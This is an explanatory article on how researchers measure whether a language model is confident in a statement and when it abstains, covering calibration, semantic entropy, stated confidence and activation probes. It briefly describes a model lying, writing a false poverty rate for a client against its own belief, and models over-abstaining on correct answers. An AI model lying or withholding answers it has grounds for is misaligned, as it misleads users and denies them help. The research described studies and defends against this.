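# Telling when a language model is confident in a statement or unsure of it, and abstaining when it is unsure

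## Believing, disbelieving and being unsure

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use one to write their answers piece by piece. Some of their statements are based on facts the network learned in training, and others are guesses. Confidence estimation means telling the two apart, usually by giving each statement a score for how strongly the model's knowledge supports it. If the score is low, the system can abstain by withholding the statement or answering "I don't know".

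The wording of an answer gives little help in telling whether a model is confident, because a fact, a firm error and a guess all fill the same place in a sentence, in the same assured tone. A model that has stored Barack Obama's birthplace completes the sentence "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Honolulu". But Obama's name appears near Chicago in many training texts, and *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this association can lead a model to write "Chicago" instead, through much the same internal process that produces its correct answers. A model with nothing stored about the person still completes the sentence. For the obscure name Brenda Johnston, an example from the paper, it may offer "Portland".

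Both kinds of error are common. Cheang and colleagues gave 12,293 prompts of this sort to Llama-3-8B, a small open model, which completed 3,506 of them correctly. They sorted the errors by blocking the flow of information from the person's name to the end of the sentence and measuring how far the model's prediction shifted. In 1,406 errors it shifted strongly, so the wrong answer had come from something the model associated with the name. In the other 7,381, the prediction hardly depended on the name. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes models' tendency to guess instead of admitting ignorance to training and to benchmarks that, like many school exams, reward a lucky guess more than a blank answer.

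### Two thresholds, three states

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, give a definition that fits these cases. Write φ for a statement, ¬φ for its negation and K for the knowledge that the model acquired in training. Two thresholds, ζ for the statement and ξ for its negation, then mark off three states:

- positive belief: P(φ | K) ≥ ζ
- disbelief: P(¬φ | K) ≥ ξ
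- unsure: P(φ | K) < ζ and P(¬φ | K) < ξ

Their labels are "true", "false" and "neither". "Positive belief", "disbelief" and "unsure" are safer names, because the three conditions refer only to the model and not to the world outside it. The system's designer chooses the thresholds, and raising them enlarges the unsure region. If the two probabilities add up to one, the thresholds should add up to more than one, or a statement and its negation could both meet their thresholds.

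*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) gives an example of how the numbers might arise. Suppose we ask a model 100 times who directed the film *Fight Club*. If it answers "David Fincher" 95 times, its confidence that Fincher directed the film is about 95%. If it answers Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, that confidence is about 40%. If both thresholds are 0.8, the model in the first case has a positive belief that Fincher directed the film and disbelieves that Tarantino did, since at least 95 answers contradict this. In the second case it is unsure about Fincher, with 0.4 for the statement and 0.6 against.

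"Belief" is a working term here and does not imply that a model is conscious or has a mind. The definition requires only that a model's stored knowledge can support a statement strongly, weakly or not at all, and that this support leaves measurable traces. Keeling and Street consider it plausible, though unproven, that language models have degrees of confidence, and they warn that the usual ways of measuring them may fail to track them even if they exist.

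Many detectors distinguish only two of the three states, believing and disbelieving. A common design trains a small classifier on the model's internal activations, using sentences that people have labelled true or false. The classifier returns the probability of "true" and assigns the remainder to "false", which assumes that P(φ | K) = 1 − P(¬φ | K). Weak support for a statement therefore counts as strong support for its negation. For example, the test set of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad includes the sentence "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Both names are invented, so the model has no grounds for believing or disbelieving the sentence, but the classifier must still score it somewhere between false and true. Nothing in the classifier's training pushes such sentences towards the middle, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad show a two-way classifier scoring them as confidently true or confidently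 false.

A score of 0.5 has two possible causes. The language model may have no support either way, or the classifier may be unable to separate true from false in sentences of that kind. A classifier that had learned nothing would also return 0.5 for "Paris is in France". The raw output is often a distance from a dividing line, which a formula converts to a number between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability but isn't one. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad address this with sAwMIL, a three-class probe that has separate detectors for believing, disbelieving and being unsure.

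### Truth, belief and assertion

To study lying, *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes whether a sentence is true, whether the model's knowledge supports it, and whether the model writes it. A model is inaccurate when its belief differs from the truth, and it lies when it writes something that differs from its belief to get a reader to accept it. Suppose a model gives the correct US poverty rate for 2020, 11.4%, whenever someone asks neutrally, but writes "below 5%" in a speech for a client. Its statement is false even though its belief is accurate. To establish the belief, Ren and colleagues ask the model three times without any pressure and, for yes-or-no matters, add two indirect questions. If the replies conflict or show no knowledge, the researchers record "no belief", which corresponds roughly to being unsure.

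That groundwork is necessary because, as *Did you lie?* (2026) stresses, the same behaviour can come from quite different beliefs. Without evidence of what a model believes, nobody can tell a lie from an error or a guess.

A model can also write something that conflicts with what it has stored without doing anything like lying. Many people, asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, reply "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, call the same thing in models a "semantic illusion", an error that disappears under some rewording of the question that adds no information. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, produced such errors in three open models by taking questions that a model consistently answered correctly, changing the prompt without changing its meaning, and collecting the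 wrong answers. Between 9% and 43% of these came with high certainty. A confidence score computed from a single draft can therefore be high even when the model's knowledge, tested with another wording, supports a different answer, which is a reason to test a statement under more than one wording.

"It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could well be true, yet nobody can sensibly say it. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual explanation, that people who assert something present themselves as believing it or having grounds for it. Philosophers still dispute whether a language model can assert anything in this sense, but readers will tend to treat its plain declarative sentences like anyone else's, and so credit the model with grounds that it may not have. Asking the model how sure it is does not settle whether it has them. *When Linguistic and Internal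 Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, across 30 models, confidence expressed in words was on average only weakly associated with confidence computed from the model's output probabilities.

Confidence detection aims at the middle question, what the model's knowledge supports, so a firmly held falsehood passes as a confident statement. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) isolated the errors that a model repeated, with the same meaning, in all of 15 extra samples, and tested detectors by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, a method that looks for disagreement among sampled answers scored 0.88 on errors that varied from sample to sample and 0.46 on the repeated ones. A classifier on the model's activations fell less, from 0.92 to 0.79. Cheang and colleagues found the same split on Llama-3-8B,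 with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93 for guesses such as Portland and 0.48 to 0.69 for errors such as Chicago.

Bigger models do not clearly reduce the problem. In the model families that Tan and colleagues examined, varying errors became much rarer with size, while the number of repeated errors stayed level or rose slightly. These were open models of up to 72 billion parameters from 2024, so the trend may not carry over to the strongest systems of 2026, but the argument applies at any size. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call confident errors "honest mistakes" and see no cure for them except better knowledge. In a study of 14 methods for detecting or reducing such errors, Kim and colleagues found that the detectors flagged confident errors less readily than answers in which the model openly expressed doubt, even though readers of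 confident errors have no other warning.

### Missing knowledge and open questions

A model can be unsure for two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty, such as uncertainty about Brenda Johnston's birthplace, comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data or training could remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin toss, where more training would not improve on a forecast of 50%.

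With language, aleatoric uncertainty more often comes from the question. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) notes that a model may know the answer and still produce several valid responses, because the question is ambiguous or allows more than one answer. For example, a well-informed model asked repeatedly for a city on the Danube may name Vienna, Budapest and Belgrade. This variation resembles guessing when uncertainty is measured over the question, but it disappears when uncertainty is measured over each statement, since the model can believe both that Vienna lies on the Danube and that Budapest does.

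A single figure for the spread of a model's answers hides other differences too. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *KScope*, compare a model that divides its answers 45, 45 and 10 percent among three options with one that divides them 60, 20 and 20. Entropy, a standard measure of spread, is about 1.37 bits for both, although the first model gives two answers equally often and the second gives one answer far more often than the others.

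The right response to doubt also depends on its cause. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that an ambiguous request calls for a clarifying question. If the model is missing a fact, it needs to search or ask someone who knows. Ensembles are one way to estimate these two kinds of doubt separately.

### How to judge a confidence score

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives five answers a confidence of 0.9, and four of them are right. It gives the other five a confidence of 0.6, and two of them are right. These ten answers can illustrate the four measures that most of the research uses.

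Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. The model is overconfident in both groups, since it got 80% right where it claimed 90% confidence and 40% right where it claimed 60%. The expected calibration error averages these gaps, weighting each by its group's share of the answers, which gives 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. Changing the groups' confidences to 0.8 and 0.4 would reduce the error to zero. So would giving all ten answers a confidence of 0.6, since six are right. Yona and colleagues use a constant score like this to show that perfect calibration can be useless, because the score doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

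AUROC measures that missing ability as the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The score orders 12 of them correctly, ties on 10 and gets 2 backwards, so AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71. Relabelling the groups 0.8 and 0.4 doesn't change AUROC, because the order stays the same. The constant score of 0.6 has an AUROC of 0.5.

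An AUROC of 0.71 is realistic. In the literature that Yona and colleagues reviewed, most values for factual questions lay between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation, a system with an AUROC of 0.71 and errors in 25% of its answers had to discard 52% of its correct answers to cut its error rate to 5%.

Coverage and selective accuracy describe a system at a given confidence threshold. If the system answers only when its confidence is 0.8 or more, it answers five of the ten questions, a coverage of 50%. Four of those five answers are right, so selective accuracy is 80%, up from 60% when it answered everything. But it also withholds two correct answers, which is over-abstention. Neither figure means much alone, since a system can reach high selective accuracy by answering almost nothing. Risk-coverage curves plot the error rate among answered questions against coverage as the threshold varies.

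### From draft to decision

In a working system, the model first drafts an answer. A detector then scores the draft, or each statement in it, and finally a rule compares the score with one or more thresholds. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) represents the outcome as a number r(x, y) for a question x and a draft y, where 0 means that the system returns the draft and 1 means that it abstains entirely. Values in between mean partial abstention, such as answering while expressing doubt. The scheme also allows abstention for reasons other than low confidence, for instance when nobody could answer the question or when an answer would do harm.

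If the score is high enough, the system releases the statement. If not, it can discard the draft, have the model write another, and check that one the same way. Regenerating looks most promising when the model disbelieves its draft, since its knowledge then points to a different answer; when the model is unsure, the new draft may be just another guess. The system can also weaken the statement, changing "Brenda Johnston was born in Portland" to "possibly in Portland, but I am not certain". Yona and colleagues favour this option because abstaining from every answer held with a well-calibrated 60% confidence would discard the 60% that are correct. Abstention suits cases where even a hedged error would do damage, or where the guess is too poor to be worth reading. If the question needs an answer that the model cannot supply, the system can refer it to a person, together with the draft and its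 score.

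## Confidence read from what the model writes

The simplest detectors score a draft from the model's output alone, without access to the network's internal activations. Some need only the text. Others also need the probabilities the model assigned to the words it wrote, which many commercial services withhold. *SENECA* (2026) calls these two groups black-box and grey-box methods.

### Token probability and entropy

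A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. The probability of a whole answer s to a question x is the product of the steps:

P(s | x) = P(s₁ | x) × P(s₂ | s₁, x) × … × P(s_N | s₁ … s_N₋₁, x)

Suppose an answer has three tokens, with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Their product, 0.36, is the probability of the whole answer. A longer answer has more numbers below one to multiply, so it would look doubtful just for being long. The usual correction averages the logarithms of the probabilities and converts the result back into a typical probability per token, here 0.71. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, note that this correction has had some success in practice but has little theory behind it.

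Token entropy accounts for the tokens the model might have chosen at a given step as well as the one it chose. It is −Σ p ln p over the vocabulary, which is zero when a single token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads. For a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of the letters A to D already form a confidence score. All these figures come from probabilities the model computes while writing the draft, so they take almost no extra computation if the service provides them.

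Their main weakness is that they mix doubt about the answer with doubt about the wording. The probability of one answer is split among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", so each can have a low probability even when the model has no doubt about the city. Results also differ greatly between models. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of detectors on three sets of questions, perplexity (a score based on the average log-probability per token) had a mean AUROC of 0.73 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.57 for Mistral-7B.

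Still, token probabilities can carry information that a single text does not. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) tested models from four families on common facts, surprising facts, invented facts and unanswerable questions. With all models pooled, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.757, compared with 0.63 for answer length, and no combination of text features exceeded 0.70. But when a system could check only 10%, 20% or 30% of the answers, choosing them by entropy beat the text-based methods by only 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points. Entropy also failed on citations, because the models wrote invented ones with more certainty than real ones.

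Mason and Anand also give a formal argument that text is not enough. Take the question "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" If the study exists, the model should report its conclusion, and if it doesn't, the model should abstain. A supervisor who sees one fluent answer and lacks the resources to check it has the same evidence in both cases, so they can't reward the model for treating the cases differently. The proof depends on the supervisor seeing only one answer and not checking it. Asking the same question ten times and getting ten different conclusions would give the supervisor some evidence, from text alone, that the model is unsure.

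### Self-evaluation and stated confidence

A model can also judge its own answer. In P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, the model is given its answer and must choose between (a) true and (b) false. The score is the probability that the model gives to "a", even if it writes "b". Farquhar and colleagues used a stronger version, in which the prompt also includes several alternative answers from the same model and up to 20 worked examples with the correct verdicts. The basic version requires one extra question to the model and the probability of one token. The stronger version also requires generating the alternatives and having some questions with known answers.

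If the service hides probabilities, the system can ask the model in words whether its answer is correct. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes one such method, BSDetector, which scores the reply "correct" as 1, "not sure" as 0.5 and "incorrect" as 0, and combines this score with the agreement among several answers.

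Stated confidence takes even less compute, because the model only writes a few extra tokens next to its answer, such as "Confidence: 0.78". How well this works depends on how the prompt asks for the number. Wang and Zhang compared 24 text-only methods on four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. Asking a model to reason, answer and then rate its answer gave an average AUROC of 0.72 on open-ended questions. The average rose to 0.77 when the model had to list several candidate answers and divide a total of 1 among them and "none of the above", for example Paris 0.62, London 0.18, Berlin 0.05 and none of these 0.15, probably because this format makes the model compare the alternatives. Inferring a number from phrases such as "I am not very sure" worked worst, at 0.70.

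Stated confidence did far worse in Mason and Anand's tests, where its AUROC was between 0.28 and 0.36, so the models were more confident when wrong than when right. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Wang and Zhang used standard trivia and reading questions, which have answers. Mason and Anand included questions about plausible inventions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name, and stated confidence was highest on these questions. A developer who tests stated confidence only on answerable questions may therefore not find out how it behaves when a user asks about something that does not exist.

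### Agreement among repeated answers

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. The simplest score, often called self-consistency, is the share of samples that give the same answer, as in the *Fight Club* example above. Semantic entropy extends this to the whole spread of answers:

1. The model answers the question ten times, choosing its tokens with some randomness.
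2. A second language model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if, given the question, each implies the other.
3. A formula computes the entropy of the groups, SE = −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share of the samples.

Suppose a model is asked ten times where Brenda Johnston was born and answers Portland seven times, Seattle twice and Denver once. The three groups contribute 0.7 × 0.357 = 0.250, 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.322 and 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.230, so the semantic entropy is 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Ten different cities would give 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples. Ten answers of "Portland" would give 0, even if Portland were wrong.

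This version needs only text. A second version uses token probabilities. It adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group, instead of counting the answers, and rescales the totals to sum to one. Farquhar and colleagues found that both versions performed about equally well.

Their study tested six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, on trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google queries and school arithmetic. The models answered in one sentence, without any reference text. For each question the researchers also drew one answer with almost no randomness, marked it right or wrong, and checked whether semantic entropy predicted the mark. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and question set. Entropy computed without grouping the answers by meaning reached 0.691, so the grouping alone raised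 the AUROC by about 0.10. P(True) reached 0.698, and a classifier on the model's activations reached 0.687.

The method is meant to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, wrong answers that change with the random numbers used in sampling. It is not meant to detect errors that a model has learned and repeats. It can also group answers incorrectly. When Llama 2 was asked for the date the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these answers in separate groups and wrongly rated the model as unsure.

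*When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) puts the overhead of repeated sampling at five to ten times the compute needed for a single answer. A probe can avoid repeated sampling by estimating semantic entropy from the activations of a single pass.

### Later comparisons

Semantic entropy has remained a reasonably good method since 2024, but it is no longer the best. Part of the apparent progress of competing methods came from how researchers marked answers. Many studies counted an answer as correct if it shared enough words with a reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* re-marked the answers using a language model, which agreed with human markers much more closely. For Mistral-7B, the mean AUROC of Eigenscore, a method based on internal activations, then fell from 0.82 to 0.66. The mean AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 to 0.71, and for Llama-3.1-8B it stayed at about 0.76.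 But simple measures of answer length sometimes matched or beat semantic entropy, so length is a sensible baseline for any new detector.

The newer comparison by Wang and Zhang covers stronger models. The table gives average AUROC over three sets of open-ended questions.

| Method | Answers sampled | Four models | GPT-5-mini only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one answer rated | 1 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
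| Stated confidence, divided among candidates | 1 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Same, averaged over samples | 5 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| SelfCheckGPT (do the samples support the answer?) | 5 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

Combining stated confidence with repeated sampling worked best on average. But for GPT-5-mini, a single request with divided confidence did about as well as five, and much better than semantic entropy. On one set of questions, where the model answered more than 90% correctly, sampling reduced the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.73. One model is weak evidence of a trend, but the result suggests that a developer with a strong model should try a single request before sampling repeatedly.

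### Offering "I don't know" and watching the answer

Asking a question again in a slightly different form can also show that a model is unsure. *Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) proposes a test for multiple-choice questions that needs only two requests and no probabilities. The model first answers with the original four options, then answers again with "I don't know" inserted among them at a random position. The system gives the model's answer if it is the same both times and abstains otherwise.

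The researchers tried this on four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, with 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. On average, the models got 40 of every 100 questions wrong. The test withheld about 20 of these wrong answers, along with about 9 correct ones. The researchers count both released errors and withheld correct answers as failures. The failure rate was 40.3% without the test, 29.4% with it, and 32.6% when the models simply checked their own answers.

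When "I don't know" was added as an answer option, the models seldom chose it. On one benchmark, Qwen3-4B changed 2 of its wrong answers to "I don't know" and 21 to another answer, right or wrong. So switching between answers was the main sign of a wrong answer, and the offer to abstain mattered little in itself. Adding the option also changes the positions of the others, so some of the switching may come from the new order.

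Second Guess helped most where the models were weak. Llama-3.1-8B gained over 25 points on a benchmark where it got 32% right, while Qwen3-4B gained nothing where it was already at about 85%. The models answered without reasoning first, and no large model was tested, so the method's value for stronger systems is unknown. On models that had been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a particular task, it still reduced the combined failures by 8 points. A threshold on token entropy reduced them by at most 2.5 points, because fine-tuning had made the models more certain overall.

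### What stated confidence predicts

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether the confidence a model states is an estimate of the chance that its answer is right. The model first answered a question and rated its confidence, with no mention of abstaining. It then saw its answer again and chose between giving it to a user and replying "I don't know". For multiple-choice questions, Kumaran also recorded the probability the model assigned to its chosen letter, adjusted using separate questions to make it better calibrated.

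Kumaran then used AUROC to measure how well each confidence signal predicted whether the answer was correct and how well it predicted whether the model would later abstain, and subtracted the first AUROC from the second. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating scale, stated confidence predicted abstention better than it predicted correctness, by 0.16 on average. The average difference for the letter probabilities was indistinguishable from zero. In the four models that answered without reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, the letter probabilities also predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 against 0.51 to 0.68.

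The gap could arise even if stated confidence were only a rough estimate of correctness. If the model abstained whenever its stated confidence fell below 70%, for example, stated confidence would predict abstention perfectly but correctness only roughly. To rule this out, Kumaran removed from stated confidence everything that the letter probabilities could account for. If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should be noise and predict nothing. The remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49. The test assumes that the letter probabilities capture most of the model's evidence about the answer. The result for correctness supports this assumption, because the remainder should have helped to predict correctness if the letter probabilities had missed much of that evidence.

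Stated confidence is therefore closer to a readiness to stand by the answer. That readiness is related to correctness, since all the models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones. But a system that abstains at low stated confidence will partly reproduce the choice the model would have made if offered "I don't know", including its mistakes. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that letter probabilities also predict abstention in GPT-4o, using probabilities recorded before the model could abstain. Letter probabilities are a better guide than stated confidence to whether the answer is right.

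The signals also diverge within a conversation. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tracked several of them while a user repeated a question, agreed, objected or suggested an answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when accuracy stayed the same, while the probability of the answer's tokens often rose. P(True) hardly changed unless the user argued for a wrong answer. A threshold chosen for one signal therefore cannot be reused for another, and one chosen for first answers may not suit later ones.

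### Errors repeated with high certainty

Confident errors are the most serious weakness of these signals. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) measured how many of them get past a threshold. As in *HACK*, the errors came from questions that the model otherwise answered correctly. Here the prompt had an added harmless introduction, such as a child's request for help with a school project. The threshold was the one that separated these errors from correct answers with the fewest mistakes.

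Between 10% and 40% of the errors still scored above the certainty threshold, whether certainty was measured by token probability, the gap between the two most probable tokens or semantic entropy. A stricter threshold would catch more errors but would also withhold more correct answers, many of which had low certainty. Of the three ways of abstaining the researchers tested, the one based on the diversity of sampled answers let the most errors through.

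These errors also recur across prompts more often than chance would predict. Simhi and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different introduction, a dialogue between two students, and compared the confident errors from the two versions. With Llama-3.1-8B and token probability as the measure, 27% of the errors found in either version appeared in both, versus 4% for randomly chosen errors. The larger Gemma-2-27B was as certain of its errors as Gemma-2-9B, or slightly more so.

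*Bold Claims or Self-Doubt?* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by how often the model repeats its answer when asked the same question ten times. If all ten answers agree and are wrong, the error is an "overconfident hallucination". If the most common answer appears fewer than five times, it is an "unaware hallucination". Overconfident errors have a semantic entropy of exactly 0, so any threshold that caught them would reject every answer. Unaware errors have a semantic entropy of at least 1.05 nats, which makes them easy to catch. The distinction matters because models tend towards the extremes. For Gemma-2-9B, the most common answer usually appeared either all ten times or at most five times, and seldom six to eight times.

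Asking the models did not separate the two types of error. Zhang and colleagues had eight models choose between their own wrong answer, the correct answer and "I don't know". On two trivia sets, the type of error inferred from these choices was correct in 18% to 53% of cases, while guessing would be correct in 50%.

Further questions rarely correct such errors. Tran tested 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B had kept when asked a second time. Repeating the question up to the fifth turn corrected two of them, and starting a new conversation corrected none. When given the option to abstain, the model took it for 94% of these errors, but it also over-abstained, taking the option for 62% of the correct answers it had kept.

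### The effect of post-training and reasoning

Companies build chatbots by training a base model, which only predicts text, to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic checks reward. This post-training can damage the link between confidence and accuracy. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that agreement among a model's sampled answers is well calibrated when base models answer with a word or a sentence.

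Nobody trained the models to be calibrated in this way, and Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation. Suppose a base model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. It could then predict its training texts better by making that answer a little less likely in all such cases. Training should produce this easy improvement if the model can predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed. Post-training with reinforcement learning optimizes for rewards instead of accurate prediction, and in the experiments it systematically broke the calibration. Step-by-step reasoning, where the answer depends on steps the model has not yet written, also broke it.

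Other comparisons also found differences between base models and their post-trained versions. About 20% of the errors that Simhi and colleagues collected from the base version of Mistral-7B had a token probability above 0.5. In the instruction-tuned version, about 20% were above 0.9. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive than the base version to how a question was phrased, which strengthens the case for testing a chatbot with several wordings of the same question. Developers should also reset confidence thresholds after every round of training.

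The evidence on reasoning is mixed. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. Reasoning usually worsened the calibration of the answer's probability, presumably because a model that has just argued for an answer assigns it a high probability. Yet reasoning improved the calibration of agreement among samples in all 16 comparisons. This conflicts with the result of Nakkiran and colleagues less than it seems to, because these models were worse calibrated before reasoning. For the instruction-tuned Gemma3-4B on one set of questions, reasoning reduced the calibration error of agreement from 0.45 to 0.35, which is still very poor. Kumaran found that letter probabilities lose their advantage over stated confidence in reasoning models. Stated confidence predicted correctness better in four of seven cases, probably because the uncertainty is spread over the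 whole chain of reasoning and little of it remains at the final letter.

Reasoning can distort the confidence a model states afterward. According to *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026), the stated number may reflect how fluent the reasoning was. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) identified phrases in the reasoning that push confidence too high, and improved calibration by preventing the models from writing them. But on tasks with several valid solutions, *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that models with long reasoning became less confident as the tasks got harder, while models with short reasoning stayed confident and missed more of the solutions.

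The meaning of a model's stated confidence also depends on when the system asks for it. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence stated before reasoning is about whether the model can solve the question at all, while confidence stated afterwards is about the particular answer it reached. The first can help a system decide whether to attempt a question, and the second whether to release the answer.

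## Classifiers that read the model's internal activations

While a language model writes, it computes many internal values that never appear in its output. A probe is a small classifier that uses these values to distinguish statements the model's knowledge supports from statements it does not. It adds little computation because the model produces the values anyway. Most commercial services do not reveal these values, so usually only a model's developer or someone running an open model can build a probe.

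### How a probe works

A model processes each token in a series of layers, and every layer produces a list of numbers for that token, its activation vector. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. To train a probe that separates true statements from false ones, researchers usually take four steps:

1. They collect statements and label each one true or false.
2. They run the statements through the model and save the activation vector from one layer at one token, often the last.
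3. They train a classifier to predict the labels from the saved vectors.
4. They repeat this for other layers and keep the layer that works best on statements outside the training set.

Most probes are linear. A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight, then adds up the products and a constant:

s = w · h + b

Here h is the activation vector, w holds the weights and b is the constant. A positive score means "true" and a negative one "false". For example, if the vector were just (2, −1), the weights (0.5, −1) and the constant −0.5, the score s would be 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. The formula 1 / (1 + e^−s) converts this to 0.82, but as noted earlier, such a number is not a true probability.

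The weights also define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far a vector lies along it, which is why researchers speak of a "truth direction". Some probes replace the weighted sum with a small neural network, which can pick up more complicated patterns but usually needs more examples.

In Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's experiments, the best layer for the classifier to read was usually between a third and three quarters of the way through the network. The same method also works on a model's own drafts, labeled "right" or "wrong".

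### Two-way truth probes

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell established the basic design by training a small neural network to classify statements as true or false from a model's activations. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used a much simpler classifier, in which the truth direction is the average activation vector of the true statements minus that of the false ones.

Collin Burns and colleagues showed how to find such a direction without human labels. Their method takes pairs of contradictory statements and looks for a direction that scores one statement as true and the other as false, with neither score close to 0.5. This assumes that the model treats one statement in every pair as true, even when it has no information about the subject.

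Training with labels does not solve this problem. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested several two-way probes, counting a statement as "neither" if its score did not clearly fit one of the two labels, but this seldom happened. One probe, applied to Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, classified 35% of statements about invented words as true, 65% as false and none as neither.

### sAwMIL, a three-way probe

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trace such failures to three assumptions. One, described earlier, is that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of a single line.

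Human labels also don't necessarily show what the model knows. People can check on a map that the statement "Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model may never have encountered Bissau in training. A probe trained on that label then learns what people know about the city.

The remaining assumption is that the last token carries the signal. The sentence "The city of Riga is in Latvia." makes no claim that could be true or false until the word "Latvia". A probe on the full stop works only if the model carries the information forward to that token. When the researchers applied a two-way probe to every token, it often confidently classified words such as "the" and "city" as true or false.

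Their alternative, sAwMIL, stands for sparse-aware multiple-instance learning. It treats a statement as a bag of tokens with one label for the whole bag. To train a detector for true statements, the researchers treat true statements as positive bags and everything else as negative bags. A positive bag should contain at least one token that carries the signal, while a negative bag should contain none. Training has three stages:

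1. A support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that looks for the widest gap between two groups, learns from the bags. Every token in a negative bag should score −1 or less. In a positive bag of n tokens, only the average has to reach (2 − n)/n. For ten tokens this is −0.8, the average of one +1 and nine −1s.
2. The researchers score all the tokens in the positive bags with this SVM and relabel them. A token stays positive only if it is among the highest-scoring ones and belongs to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia". The rest become negative.
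3. A new SVM learns from the individual tokens with their new labels, and this is the finished detector.

The researchers train three detectors in this way, is-true, is-false and is-neither. Softmax regression then combines their scores. It rescales each detector's score g to z = αg + β, with α and β learned separately for each detector, and converts the three results into probabilities that add up to one:

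p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_true) + exp(z_false) + exp(z_neither))

If the rescaled scores are 2 for true, 0 for false and −1 for neither, the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Finally, conformal prediction sets thresholds on held-out examples so that the probe abstains, an outcome separate from the label "neither", when several labels remain plausible or none does.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad wrote three datasets for training and testing, with roughly equal numbers of positive and negated sentences.

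| Dataset | True | False | Neither | Example of "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 2,768 | 2,732 | 1,752 | The city of Staakess is located in Marbate. |
| Medical indications | 2,961 | 2,942 | 1,000 | Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia. |
| Word definitions | 2,520 | 2,480 | 3,500 | Kharter is not a synonym of a greging. |

The real facts come from databases of places, drugs and words. A program made the names for the "neither" statements by recombining short letter sequences from real names. The researchers removed any generated name that was real or closely resembled a real one, which left 219 of the 500 city names. They tested 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with about 3 to 15 billion parameters. Nine were chat models.

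### Accuracy, transfer and steering

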